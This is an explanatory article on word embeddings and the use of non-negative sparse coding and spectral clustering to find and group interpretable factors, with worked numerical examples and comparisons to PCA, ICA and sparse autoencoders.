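# Sparse, grouped factors in word embeddings and how they are checked

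## Word vectors and why their dimensions cannot be read

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes these lists from a large body of text, so that words used in similar surroundings get similar numbers. The list is also called a word vector because its numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Each position in the list is one dimension, and 300 dimensions is a common choice. Word vectors serve as input to programs that sort documents, search text or answer questions, and large language models build on the same idea. But the 300 numbers for "hospital" are unlikely to include one that stands for medicine, for buildings or for being a noun.

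Because the dimensions of word vectors cannot be read directly, researchers use sparse coding, also known as dictionary learning, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few building blocks from a larger learned set, hoping that a person can tell what each block stands for. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, did this for several well-known sets of word vectors and could give most of the blocks plain names, such as "medical", "royal" or "superlative". How meaningful these names are depends on how the vectors were made and why their original dimensions have no names.

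### From neighbouring words to numbers

Word embeddings are based on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same other words. This is now called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi", which means water spinach. A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces, will guess that it is a green similar to spinach, because "spinach" occurs in similar sentences. Embedding methods use arithmetic to get the same effect.

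word2vec came out of Google in 2013. In the version that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe, skip-gram with negative sampling, every word gets two vectors: a word vector for its appearances as the word in focus, and a context vector for its appearances as a neighbour of other words. All of them start out as random numbers. The program runs through the text, takes a word and one of its neighbours, say "France" and "Paris", multiplies the word vector of the one by the context vector of the other, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, w·c. An S-shaped function, σ, turns it into a probability that the pair is genuine. The program also draws a few random words as fake neighbours, between two and five when the text is large, and then nudges the vectors so that log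 σ(w·c) rises for the real neighbour and log σ(−w·n) rises for each fake neighbour n. One of the team's training sets held a billion words of news, with a vocabulary of 692,000.

GloVe, developed at Stanford, fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) observe that ratios between these co-occurrence frequencies reflect meaning. In a text of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. The ratio is closer to 1 for "water" (1.36), which is related to both, and for "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither. So that differences between vectors reproduce such ratios, they fit w·c + b + b′ to log X, where X is the count for the pair and b and b′ are adjustable numbers, one for each word. Training minimises the squared error over all pairs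 that occur in the text, with less weight on rare pairs because their counts are noisy. The method is still in use, and *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) presents vectors retrained on the 2024 Wikipedia, the Gigaword news archive and part of Dolma, a large mixed collection. The results that Zhang and colleagues report come mostly from GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, a scrape of the web.

fastText addresses a weakness that word2vec and GloVe share, which is that both ignore spelling. Nothing links "sing" to "singing" except the company the two happen to have in the text. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, keep the skip-gram objective but build each word's vector by adding up vectors for the letter sequences inside it, three to six characters long, with a mark at either end of the word. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the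 three-character pieces of "where": `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`, plus the whole word `<where>`. With the longer pieces that makes fifteen vectors in the sum. The end marks keep the `her` inside "where" apart from the pronoun. A word that never occurred in the training text still gets a vector this way, and grammar comes through better, most of all in heavily inflected languages: accuracy on Czech grammatical analogies rose from 52.8 to 77.8 per cent. On analogies about meaning the letters brought no gain, and in German they cost about four points. A later variant, in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017), adds the average of the letter-sequence vectors to an ordinary vector for the word.

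### Cosine similarity

People usually compare two word vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, called cosine similarity. It equals the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A word's nearest neighbour is the other word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with its own, though some authors use straight-line distance instead.

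A small example needs no training at all. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words occur close to one another, and one can use the rows of such a table directly as vectors:

| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

For "digital" and "information" the dot product is 5×5 + 1,683×3,982 + 1,670×3,325 = 12,254,481. The lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.996. The same calculation for "cherry" and "information" gives a cosine of 0.018, so "digital" is the nearest neighbour of "information" in this tiny vocabulary. "Information" has about twice the counts of "digital", but dividing by the lengths keeps this from affecting the result.

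Every column in this table has a plain meaning, but the table needs one column for each word in the vocabulary. That makes tens of thousands of columns, and nearly all the entries are zero. An embedding compresses the same sort of information into 300 columns, which no longer have plain meanings.

### Why the axes have no meaning of their own

Suppose two words have the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 0.96. Rotating the plane clockwise by 45 degrees changes the vectors to (4.95, 0.71) and (4.95, −0.71), but the dot product, the cosine and the distance between the two points stay the same. The words originally differed slightly on both dimensions. Now they agree on the first and have opposite signs on the second, so someone reading the second dimension might well suppose that it marks a contrast between the two words.

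Both versions get the same score in training. word2vec, GloVe and fastText score vectors using dot products between word vectors (or vectors for their letter pieces) and context vectors. Applying the same rotation Q to both tables gives (Qw)·(Qc) = w·c for every pair, so every prediction and every error stays the same. GloVe's extra numbers b and b′ are not part of the space, so the rotation does not change them. The objective therefore does not favour any set of axes over another, and the final axes depend on the random starting numbers and other accidents of the run.

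*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that the word vectors can also be stretched or sheared without changing the fit, as long as the context vectors undergo the compensating change. Any invertible matrix can be used, so with 300 dimensions the fit leaves 300×300 = 90,000 numbers undetermined. Of these changes, only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines, so two tables that fit the text equally well can give the same word different neighbours. Carrington and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the reported differences in quality between embedding methods.

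A penalty on long vectors removes the stretching but does not fix the orientation. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) show in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that, for skip-gram, any orientation of the table remains as good as any other. They also note that flipping the sign of every number in both tables changes no dot product, so the average of any given entry over all the equally good solutions is zero.

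The rotation argument concerns what training rewards, so a particular axis could still line up with something readable by luck or through some quirk of the optimisation. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) lists the top-ranked words on five dimensions of a published 50-dimensional embedding, trained on a billion words of Wikipedia. These are the five dimensions on which words vary most. One has "sergeant, comments, critics, she, videos", and another has "due, positive, equal, focus, respect, better". A third has "combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval", where a reader looking for a theme could find a nautical one, since ships have bows and sailors trim sails. Five dimensions of one small embedding are a small sample, but they look the way the rotation argument would lead one to expect.

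### Ways of looking that avoid the axes

The simplest way to inspect an embedding without reading its coordinates is to list a word's nearest neighbours. For "sweet", one set of word2vec vectors gives sensible neighbours: "honey", "candy", "juice" and "chocolate". But the cosine between two words is a single number, and words can be related in many ways. "Man" and "woman" are close because both refer to human beings, but they are also opposites in gender, and one number cannot represent both facts. Pennington and colleagues raised this problem with distances, and Zhang and colleagues later repeated it. "Coffee" and "cup" present a similar problem because they are related but not at all alike.

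t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, draws a map. It shifts points about on a flat sheet until words that were close in the full space are close on the sheet, and the result often shows handsome islands of months, animals or surnames. To fit 300 dimensions onto two it has to bend the space, though, and directions do not survive the bending. If the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same arrow for France as for Japan, the two arrows may point anywhere on the map. Each word also remains a single dot, with no sign of what went into it.

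Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and projects the points onto the top two, keeping straight lines straight. Mikolov and colleagues applied it to the 1,000-dimensional vectors of a set of countries and their capital cities. The relation between country and capital was clearly visible in the plot, although nobody had supplied any information about what a capital is. PCA gets no labels, so the pattern means that the relation accounts for a good part of the differences among those words. But somebody had to choose the words, and the same analysis is opaque when run on the whole vocabulary, as Zhang and colleagues note, because thousands of relations have to fit into two directions. PCA can confirm a relation that a person already has in mind, but it is of little use for finding a new one.

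### A vector as a sum of parts

Zhang and colleagues take the PCA plots of hand-picked word pairs as a clue that each relation shown may come from a more elementary direction, which they call a word factor, and that each word vector may be a sum of a few factors in varying amounts. If so, a program should be able to recover the factors from the whole table of vectors without anyone choosing pairs. Rotating the space rotates the factors with it and leaves their amounts unchanged. Stretching the space can change the factors, because it changes which reconstruction errors count as large. The factors therefore depend on the particular table that training happened to produce, but not on its axes.

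*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces the general idea to a 1990 definition by Paul Smolensky, in which the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and B. The paper then follows the idea from word vectors to current work on large language models.

Mikolov and colleagues offer a reason why parts of meaning can be added. In skip-gram, a word vector is linearly related to the logarithms of the probabilities of neighbouring words, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. The sum of two vectors therefore favours neighbours that both words favour, which is why "Russian" plus "river" is close to "Volga River". By the same reasoning, a factor would adjust the odds of a word's neighbours in a standard way, raising some and lowering others. Zhang and colleagues guess similarly that factors correspond to sub-categories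 of context. This explanation fits "queen", whose neighbours should be those of a royal word and a female word together. It fits an ambiguous word such as "apple" less well, because hardly any sentence is about both the fruit and the company.

After training, word vectors are only a table with a row for each word, so talk of what "the model has learned" needs some care. Saying that the model has learned about medicine may mean merely that the rows for "hospital", "nurse" and "clinic" share a direction that most other rows lack, which can be checked from the table alone. People often also mean that the direction reflects regularities in the text, and that the same search would not have found it in arbitrary numbers. Checking this requires a comparison with random vectors or a random set of factors. A stronger claim is that altering the direction alters a prediction. Skip-gram predicts neighbouring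 words from word vectors and context vectors together, so testing this claim also requires the context table, which users of word vectors commonly discard.

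## Factors that add up to a word vector

Zhang and colleagues model each word vector x as a sum of factors plus a small remainder:

x = Φα + ε, where no entry of α is negative.

Φ (phi) is the dictionary, a table with 300 rows and 1,000 columns in which each column is one factor. α (alpha) is the word's list of 1,000 activations, most of them zero. The product Φα multiplies each factor by its activation and adds up the results. ε (epsilon) is the difference between x and this sum, and is modeled as random noise that is small compared with x. The program estimates both the factors and the activations from the word vectors alone.

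### Solving two problems in turn

Searching for factors and activations at the same time is awkward, but either search is manageable while the other half stands still. Training therefore alternates between them. Let X hold a batch of word vectors as its columns, and let A hold their activations. With the factors fixed, the program looks for the activations that minimise

½‖X − ΦA‖² + λ Σ|α|, with every α at least 0.

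With the activations fixed, it looks for the factors that minimise

½‖X − ΦA‖², with no factor longer than 1.

The squared term adds up the squared differences between the true numbers and the rebuilt ones (the ½ only makes the calculus tidier). The term with λ (lambda) is a penalty on activation. Each unit of activation adds λ to the penalty, whichever factor it belongs to, so a factor is active only where it reduces the squared term by more than it adds to the penalty. This penalty also makes unused activations exactly zero, not just small. If the penalty were on the squares of the activations, a tiny activation would add almost nothing to it, and almost every factor would keep one.

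The length of the factors is limited because, as Hoyer points out in *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002), one could otherwise double every factor and halve every activation. The sum would stay the same while the sparsity penalty fell by half, and repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero.

Each of the two problems is convex, so a point where no small change lowers the total is also the best point overall. The search for activations is convex because the penalty is on their summed size. Klindt and colleagues call this search non-convex and computationally intractable, which fits a penalty on the number of active factors instead. The joint problem, in which factors and activations both vary, is not convex, as Faruqui and colleagues also note for their own version. Alternating between the two problems can therefore settle on one dictionary even though another would score better.

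### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose that word vectors have two dimensions and the dictionary has three factors of length 1, "flat" (1, 0), "upright" (0, 1) and "slanted" (0.6, 0.8). The word vector to rebuild is x = (1.2, 1.6), and λ is 0.5. Infinitely many mixtures of the factors give x exactly, including 2 of slanted, 1.2 of flat plus 1.6 of upright, and 0.6 of flat plus 0.8 of upright plus 1 of slanted. The choice among them depends on the penalty.

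| Flat | Upright | Slanted | Rebuilt vector | Half squared error | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | (0.7, 1.1) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | (0.9, 1.2) | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Using flat and upright only, the lowest total is 1.15. Slanted alone does better, with 0.875 at an activation of 1.5.

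No mixture of the three factors does better than the slanted factor alone, which leaves a remainder of (1.2, 1.6) − (0.9, 1.2) = (0.3, 0.4). Adding a small amount of a factor reduces half the squared error at a rate equal to the factor's dot product with this remainder. The rate is 0.3 for flat and 0.4 for upright, both below the penalty of 0.5 per unit, so adding either one raises the total. For slanted the rate is 0.6×0.3 + 0.8×0.4 = 0.5, which equals the penalty, so neither raising nor lowering its amount helps. Since no small change lowers the total and the problem is convex, no large change lowers it either.

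The best answer still understates the amount. The word contains 2 of the slanted factor, but the method gives 1.5. With a single factor, the total is ½(2 − a)² + 0.5a, which is lowest at a = 2 − 0.5. The method subtracts the same 0.5 from other true amounts, so 0.6 becomes 0.1, and anything below 0.5 becomes 0. Klindt and colleagues trace this shrinkage to a 1996 paper by Robert Tibshirani and note that neural network researchers encountered it again in 2024 under the name "feature suppression". Shrinkage also distorts proportions. If a word contains 2 of one factor and 1 of another at right angles to it, the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, so a ratio of two to one becomes three to one. A chart of a word's activations is therefore a better guide to which factors matter most than to how much each contributes.

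### Adding without cancelling

Sparse coding came to words from the study of vision. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) looked for a way to describe photographs of natural scenes using only a few active elements for each picture. The resulting elements resembled the response patterns of simple cells, nerve cells in the first visual area of the cortex. Bruno Olshausen also co-wrote the word-factor preprint with three others. The 1997 set of elements, or dictionary, was already overcomplete, meaning that it held more elements than the pictures had effective dimensions. Elements in such a dictionary overlap, so many different mixtures produce the same picture, as in the worked example.

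In that version, elements could also be subtracted. Hoyer objected that features which cancel one another do not fit the ordinary idea of parts forming a whole. He turned to non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative values and which Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung had used to extract lips, noses and eyes from pictures of faces. Hoyer added the penalty on activation and called the result non-negative sparse coding. A second argument for excluding negative values was that a nerve cell cannot fire at a rate below zero.

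Hoyer's definition also requires the data and the factors to be non-negative. That suits pixels, but word vectors contain many negative numbers, and their signs can change when the table is rotated. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict only the activations. The biological argument for this restriction does not apply to words, so readability has to justify it. Each factor has a single list of extreme words to read, whereas allowing both signs would give it two, one at each end, which might have little to do with each other. However, opposites then need separate factors, and covering every direction in 300 dimensions takes at least 301 factors.

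Running ordinary sparse coding and then deleting the negative activations does not give the same result as requiring non-negative activations from the start, as *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) points out. Suppose there are only the flat and slanted factors, the target is (0, 1), and there is no penalty on activations. With negative activations allowed, 1.25 of slanted minus 0.75 of flat matches the target exactly. Deleting the negative part leaves 1.25 of slanted, which misses by 0.75. The best non-negative answer is 0.8 of slanted, which misses by 0.6. When negative activations are ruled out, the remaining activations have to readjust, and so do the factors over the course of training.

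One reason to use 1,000 factors is that a 300-dimensional space has at most 300 independent directions, and there is no reason to expect English to have so few topics and grammatical forms. Zhang and colleagues add that an overcomplete dictionary, which has more factors than dimensions, tends to find more accurate elementary factors and approximates vectors better for the same degree of sparsity. It also tends to produce several factors with nearly the same meaning, which they later group.

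### One training step

At each step, the program draws 100 words at random, in proportion to how often they occur in the corpus, so a common word can appear in many batches while a rare one hardly ever appears.

It then finds the activations of these words with FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, developed for problems such as sharpening blurred images. FISTA builds on an older procedure, ISTA, that repeats one small correction:

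α ← max(0, α + t[Φᵀ(x − Φα) − λ])

The expression in brackets makes the comparison from the worked example. Φᵀ(x − Φα) is the list of dot products between the factors and the current remainder, so each activation rises if its factor would remove more error than λ and falls otherwise. The number t sets the size of the step, and the max replaces negative values with zero. If t is 0.5 in the example and all activations start at zero, the first correction gives 0.35 of flat, 0.55 of upright and 0.75 of slanted. The second gives 0.30, 0.525 and 0.80. The slanted activation is rising while the other two fall, and further corrections bring it to 1.5 and the others to zero.

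ISTA converges slowly. FISTA speeds it up by adding momentum. Before each correction, it moves the activations somewhat further in the direction of their latest change, then computes the correction from that point. *ISTA and FISTA* (2013), a set of lecture notes, explains why this speed is possible even though the penalty has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. The total to be minimized is the sum of a smooth part and this penalty, which is simple enough to handle exactly, one activation at a time. After k corrections, the gap to the best total is at most on the order of 1/k², compared with a bound of 1/k for ISTA. Zhang and colleagues found that 500 corrections were enough.

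After computing the activations, the program takes a single step on the factors. For each factor, it adds up the remainders of the 100 words, weighting each by the word's activation on that factor, and shifts the factor towards the sum, which represents what its words are still missing. How far the factor should move depends on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the error curves. Inverting the full table at every step would take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues keep only its diagonal and divide by that, which gives each factor its own step size. For this error, a factor's diagonal entry is the sum of its squared activations, so factors with few or weak activations move further for the same weighted sum. The program scales any factor longer than 1 back to length 1, and in the finished dictionary every factor has length exactly 1.

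The program repeats these steps 200,000 times, which takes two to three hours on one Nvidia 1080 Ti gaming graphics card. Once the dictionary is finished, the program solves the activation problem once for every word in the vocabulary. This produces a table that people use to work out what each factor stands for.

### What other decompositions allow

Several older methods also represent vectors as combinations of directions. They differ mainly in how many directions they allow and how much of each a word can have.

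| Method | Directions in a 300-dimensional space | Amounts for one word |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | up to 300, at right angles | nearly all non-zero, either sign |
| Rotation of the axes | 300, at right angles | nearly all non-zero, either sign |
| Independent components (standard form) | up to 300, at any angle | nearly all non-zero, either sign |
| Hard clustering | any number | one cluster, all or nothing |
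| Binary codes | any number | several factors, each 0 or 1 |
| Fixed number of active factors | any number | the same count for every word, any strength |
| Non-negative sparse coding | any number | varying count, any strength above 0 |

If every word in a vocabulary lies along the flat, upright or slanted factor, principal component analysis (PCA) can return only two directions, at right angles to each other, so at least one kind of word has to appear as a mixture. Rotating the axes to make them as readable as possible loses no information but has the same limit. Using a neural network does not help by itself. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that PCA already achieves the lowest error possible for an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) with only linear layers.

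Independent component analysis (ICA) is a closer relative. It looks for directions, not necessarily at right angles, whose amounts are statistically independent. Klindt and colleagues credit work published in 2003 and 2010 with using ICA to extract readable components from word vectors. Hoyer shows that if the scale is fixed on the activations instead of the factors, his objective is that of a noisy form of ICA in which the activations follow an exponential distribution. However, independence is an odd assumption for words, because a word that is active on a factor for countries is more likely than others to be active on a factor for a particular country. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of dependence to form groups.

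Hard clustering goes to the other extreme. K-means, the usual method, puts each word into one cluster, so "apple" would have to go with either the fruits or the computers. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) describe k-means as sparse coding with one active unit. Hoyer's later paper, *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, describes sparse coding as a useful middle ground between such codes and those in which all units are active at once. However, O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier study of an image-recognition network in which k-means scored higher than sparse autoencoders on measures of interpretability.

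A binary code can assign a word several factors, but it can't show how strongly each one applies. Zhang and colleagues describe the work of Faruqui and colleagues as non-negative sparse coding with binary coefficients, which fits only one of Faruqui and colleagues' two methods. Method A keeps real-valued activations, which can be positive or negative. Method B computes non-negative activations and then changes every non-zero one to 1. Faruqui and colleagues take this shortcut because the exact binary problem is intractable, with about 100 million yes-or-no unknowns for 100,000 words and 1,000 factors.

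Other researchers fix how many factors may be active. Sanjeev Arora's team did so for what they call discourse atoms, and SPINE, a sparse autoencoder for word vectors, uses a similar rule. Zhang and colleagues reject both binary codes and fixed counts because words differ in how many factors they involve and how strongly they involve them. They base this argument on the nature of words, not on an experiment comparing the options. The worked example partly supports them. A 0-or-1 code can give (1.2, 1.6) at most one unit of the slanted factor, which is half of what it contains. A limit of one active factor would serve this word better than the penalty does, because it would find the full 2 with no shrinkage. But the same limit would distort a word such as (1.6, 1.2), which is 0.7 of flat plus 1.5 of slanted, because it would leave out one of the two factors.

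### One pass or a solved problem

Sparse autoencoders, now the usual tool for breaking down the vectors inside large language models, also treat a vector as a sum of a few factors. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder computes the activations in a single step, α = σ(Wx + b), where W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each factor by its activation and adds the results, much as Φα does. To keep the activations sparse, Peng and colleagues explain, one either penalizes them with a λ term or keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero.

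Zhang and colleagues solve for each word's activations from scratch with FISTA rather than with an encoder. In the worked example, an encoder with the factors as its weights and −0.5 as its offsets would turn x = (1.2, 1.6) into activations of 0.7 for flat, 1.1 for upright and 1.5 for slanted. The factors scaled by these activations add up to (1.6, 2.3), well above x. The encoder calculates each activation separately in a single pass, so it does not lower the flat and upright activations to allow for what the slanted factor contributes. FISTA does, because it bases each correction on the part of x that is still missing from the sum.

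Training can find better encoder weights than these, but O'Neill and colleagues prove that no one-layer encoder of this kind gets every sparse combination right when there are more factors than dimensions and two or more can be active together. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap because the network learns how to infer the factors once, during training, instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each input. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is both flexible enough and well enough trained.

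Sparse autoencoders trade exactness for speed. A language model produces a new vector for every word it processes, and running 500 rounds of corrections on each takes a lot of computation. Word embeddings are a fixed table, so the exact method is practical for them. It is possible for larger models too. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) applied non-negative sparse coding to vectors from several layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in which a word's vector depends on its sentence. Solving for the activations does not improve a poor dictionary, though, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures of sparse autoencoders in its tests more to the dictionary than to the encoder.

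### What the settings decide

Drawing words by frequency changes what training optimises, because each word's total is in effect multiplied by its frequency in the objective. Faruqui and colleagues instead count every word in the vocabulary once. In the 20 million draws of a full run, a word that accounts for one in a hundred words of the corpus comes up about 200,000 times, and one that accounts for one in ten million comes up about twice. Frequency sampling should therefore favour factors that common words need, leaving rare words to be represented with those factors even if they fit less well. This has some merit, since the vector of a rare word rests on little text and is less reliable. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sampling has side effects. Fewer than a tenth of their factors are hard to name, but some of these seem to collect rare words, or frequent ones, regardless of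 meaning, which they suggest may be caused by the uneven exposure during training. The obvious check would be to train a second dictionary with equal sampling.

A larger λ leaves fewer factors active. The word (1.6, 1.2) from above contains 0.7 of flat and 1.5 of slanted. At λ = 0.5, the activations are about 0.39 and 1.19. At λ = 1.2, only slanted remains, with an activation of 0.72. Minor components disappear first, so a chart made with a high λ can make a word look purer than it is. The effect of λ also depends on the length of the vectors. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1 and chose 0.5 for GloVe vectors with an average length of 7.2. On vectors half as long, 0.5 would have the effect that 1 has on these.

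Faruqui and colleagues chose λ = 1.0 for their GloVe vectors, but their formula omits the ½ before the squared error, so the balance between error and penalty is the same as at λ = 0.5 in the formula above. Their dictionary had 3,000 factors, and 91 per cent of the activations were zero. An average word therefore had around 270 active factors, nearly as many as its original vector had numbers. A code described as "sparse" in this literature can still be tedious to read in full, and pictures of word vectors usually show the few largest activations and combine the rest.

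Faruqui and colleagues tried dictionaries of between 300 and 6,000 factors on GloVe. Average performance on their benchmark tasks rose up to 3,000 factors and then declined. Those tasks measure how useful the new vectors are as input to other programs, so the result does not show how many factors make the dictionary most readable. Zhang and colleagues mention that other settings gave qualitatively similar results, but they give no figures.

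A larger dictionary should have narrower factors. Suppose that "queen", "empress" and "princess" each consist of 2 units of a royal factor and 2 units of a female factor at right angles to it. At λ = 0.5, each part adds 0.875 to a word's loss, for a total of 1.75. A single factor for royal women, pointing halfway between the two, would reduce the loss to about 1.29 per word. If such words come up often enough in training, using a column for this compound factor lowers the total loss, and it replaces the separate "royal" and "female" factors for these words. If factors have length 1, the loss is lowest when every word has its own factor pointing along its vector, because each word then needs only one activation. That dictionary would be useless, though, because it would only repeat the vocabulary. Factors come to stand for something general only because 1,000 of them have to represent many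 more words than that.

### Why a good fit does not single out the factors

Hoyer's experiment shows that a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a method has found the factors behind the data. He made 3×3-pixel images by adding up bars from a list of ten: the six single rows and columns, and four double bars made of two neighbouring rows or columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which minimises only the reconstruction error, found the six single bars when given six factors. When given ten, it did not find even all the single bars. The six single bars already rebuild every image perfectly, because any double bar is the sum of two single ones, so adding double bars could not reduce the error further. Hoyer's method also penalises activation, which favours double bars because each replaces two activations with one, and it recovered all ten bars.

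The test's design favoured the method. Hoyer knew that there were ten features and asked for ten, and he had built the pictures from sparse, random amounts of them. More importantly, the double bars were correct only because he had included them among the features. If he had used only single bars but made neighbouring ones often appear together, the sparsity penalty would still have rewarded double bars. Word vectors have no known list of true features, so a factor for royal women could be a real unit or a combination that reduces the penalty.

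Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish two questions, one of which is whether the activations are unique once the dictionary is known. They often are. If the factors point in sufficiently random directions, theory requires on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions, where N is the number of factors and K is the number active at once. Ignoring constants, 50 active factors out of 1,000 require about 150 dimensions, and word vectors have 300. But the guarantee fails when two factors are nearly parallel, because exchanging one for the other hardly changes the sum. Zhang and colleagues find factors with nearly the same meaning. If any of these also point in nearly the same direction, the choice between them could be arbitrary.

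Without a sparsity requirement, the data do not determine the dictionary, because the activations can undo any invertible mixing of the factors, just as context vectors can for word vectors. Classical results show that sufficiently sparse and varied data do determine it, up to the order and scale of its columns. Barin-Pacela and colleagues stress that the usefulness of such guarantees depends on whether the search finds that solution. Because the problem is non-convex, an alternating search can stop at a different solution, and in practice the result seems to vary between runs. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, complain that sparse methods of this kind tend to produce different results each time they are run on word vectors.

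## Groups of factors and the meanings of group sparsity

Zhang and colleagues found sets of factors with nearly the same meaning, such as one set for the past tense and another for singular forms. A single past-tense factor may be zero for "walked" because a different one is active on that word. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort the factors into groups and interpret each group as a unit, which they expect to indicate a meaning more reliably than a single factor does.

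They introduce this step "to handle group sparsity". In statistics, that phrase usually refers to a penalty in the training objective that switches whole sets of coefficients on or off together. Their objective contains only the reconstruction error and a penalty on individual activations. They group the factors after the dictionary is finished, so a different grouping would not change any factor or activation. Other researchers do train with group penalties, but what they put into a group varies widely.

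### From activations to groups

The grouping works from the finished table of activations. To keep factors with large activations from looking related to everything, the program first divides each factor's activations by a measure of their typical size,

σⱼ = √(Σᵢ fᵢ αᵢⱼ²),

where αᵢⱼ is the activation of word i on factor j and fᵢ is the frequency of the word in the corpus. Then it computes a co-activation score for every pair of factors j and k:

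Wⱼₖ = Σᵢ fᵢ (αᵢⱼ/σⱼ)(αᵢₖ/σₖ).

This is the cosine similarity from earlier, applied to two factors' lists of activations instead of two word vectors, with frequent words counting more. Since activations are never negative, the score ranges from 0, for factors that are never active on the same word, to 1, for factors whose activations are exactly proportional. The program removes each factor's score with itself, which is always 1.

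In each row of W, the program keeps the q largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which removes many weak overlaps. The resulting matrix may not be symmetric, because factor A can be among the q closest to B without B being among the q closest to A. Adding the matrix to its transpose makes it symmetric again and doubles the score of any link that both rows kept.

The result is a network in which the factors are points and the scores are the strengths of the links. To cut it into groups, Zhang and colleagues use spectral clustering, in a version that Andrew Ng, Michael Jordan and Yair Weiss published in 2002. It starts from the normalised Laplacian,

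L = I − D^(−1/2) W_adj D^(−1/2),

where W_adj is the symmetric table, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and D holds each factor's total link strength. The program finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the amount of rescaling. Here each list has one number per factor, so k lists give every factor k coordinates. The program scales each factor's coordinates to length 1 and runs k-means on them.

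These coordinates put strongly linked factors close together. Suppose that A and B score 0.8, C and D score 0.8, B and C score 0.1, and the other pairs score 0. With k = 2, the coordinates are:

| Factor | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.73 | −0.69 |
| D | 0.69 | −0.73 |

A and B are 0.06 apart, while B and C are 1.37 apart, so k-means cuts the network at its weak link.

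The preprint gives no values for q or k, although k determines how broad the groups are. With 1,000 factors, 20 groups would average 50 factors each, and 200 groups would average 5. K-means also puts every factor into exactly one group, including factors nobody could name.

### What co-activation leaves out

In a toy example with four equally frequent country names, a "country" factor is active at 1 on all four, so its σ is 1. A "Chinese" factor is active at 1 on "China" and at 0 on the other three, so its σ is √¼ = 0.5 and its scaled activation on "China" is 2. The score for the pair is ¼ × 1 × 2 = 0.5. In a second example with four verbs, one past-tense factor is active only on "walked" and "talked", and another only on "wrote" and "sang". No word activates both, so their score is 0. A reader would give the two past-tense factors the same label and the two geographical factors different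 labels, yet the geographical pair has the higher score.

The geographical case is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues report that country names commonly combine the "country" factor with a factor specific to the country. The score measures whether two factors occur in the same words, which can happen because they complement each other or because they duplicate each other.

The sparsity penalty makes duplicate factors particularly hard to catch. Suppose two factors point in almost the same direction, with a dot product of 0.95, and a word contains 2 units of one of them. At λ = 0.5, that factor settles at 1.5 and leaves 0.5 units unexplained. Activating the other factor would reduce the error at a rate of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 per unit, less than the penalty of 0.5, so it stays at zero. The two are active together only on words that lie between them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that,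 of two similar factors, sometimes both are active on a word and sometimes only one is. They add that similar factors generally co-activate more than others do, but give no figures. Comparing the factors' directions would catch such duplicates directly.

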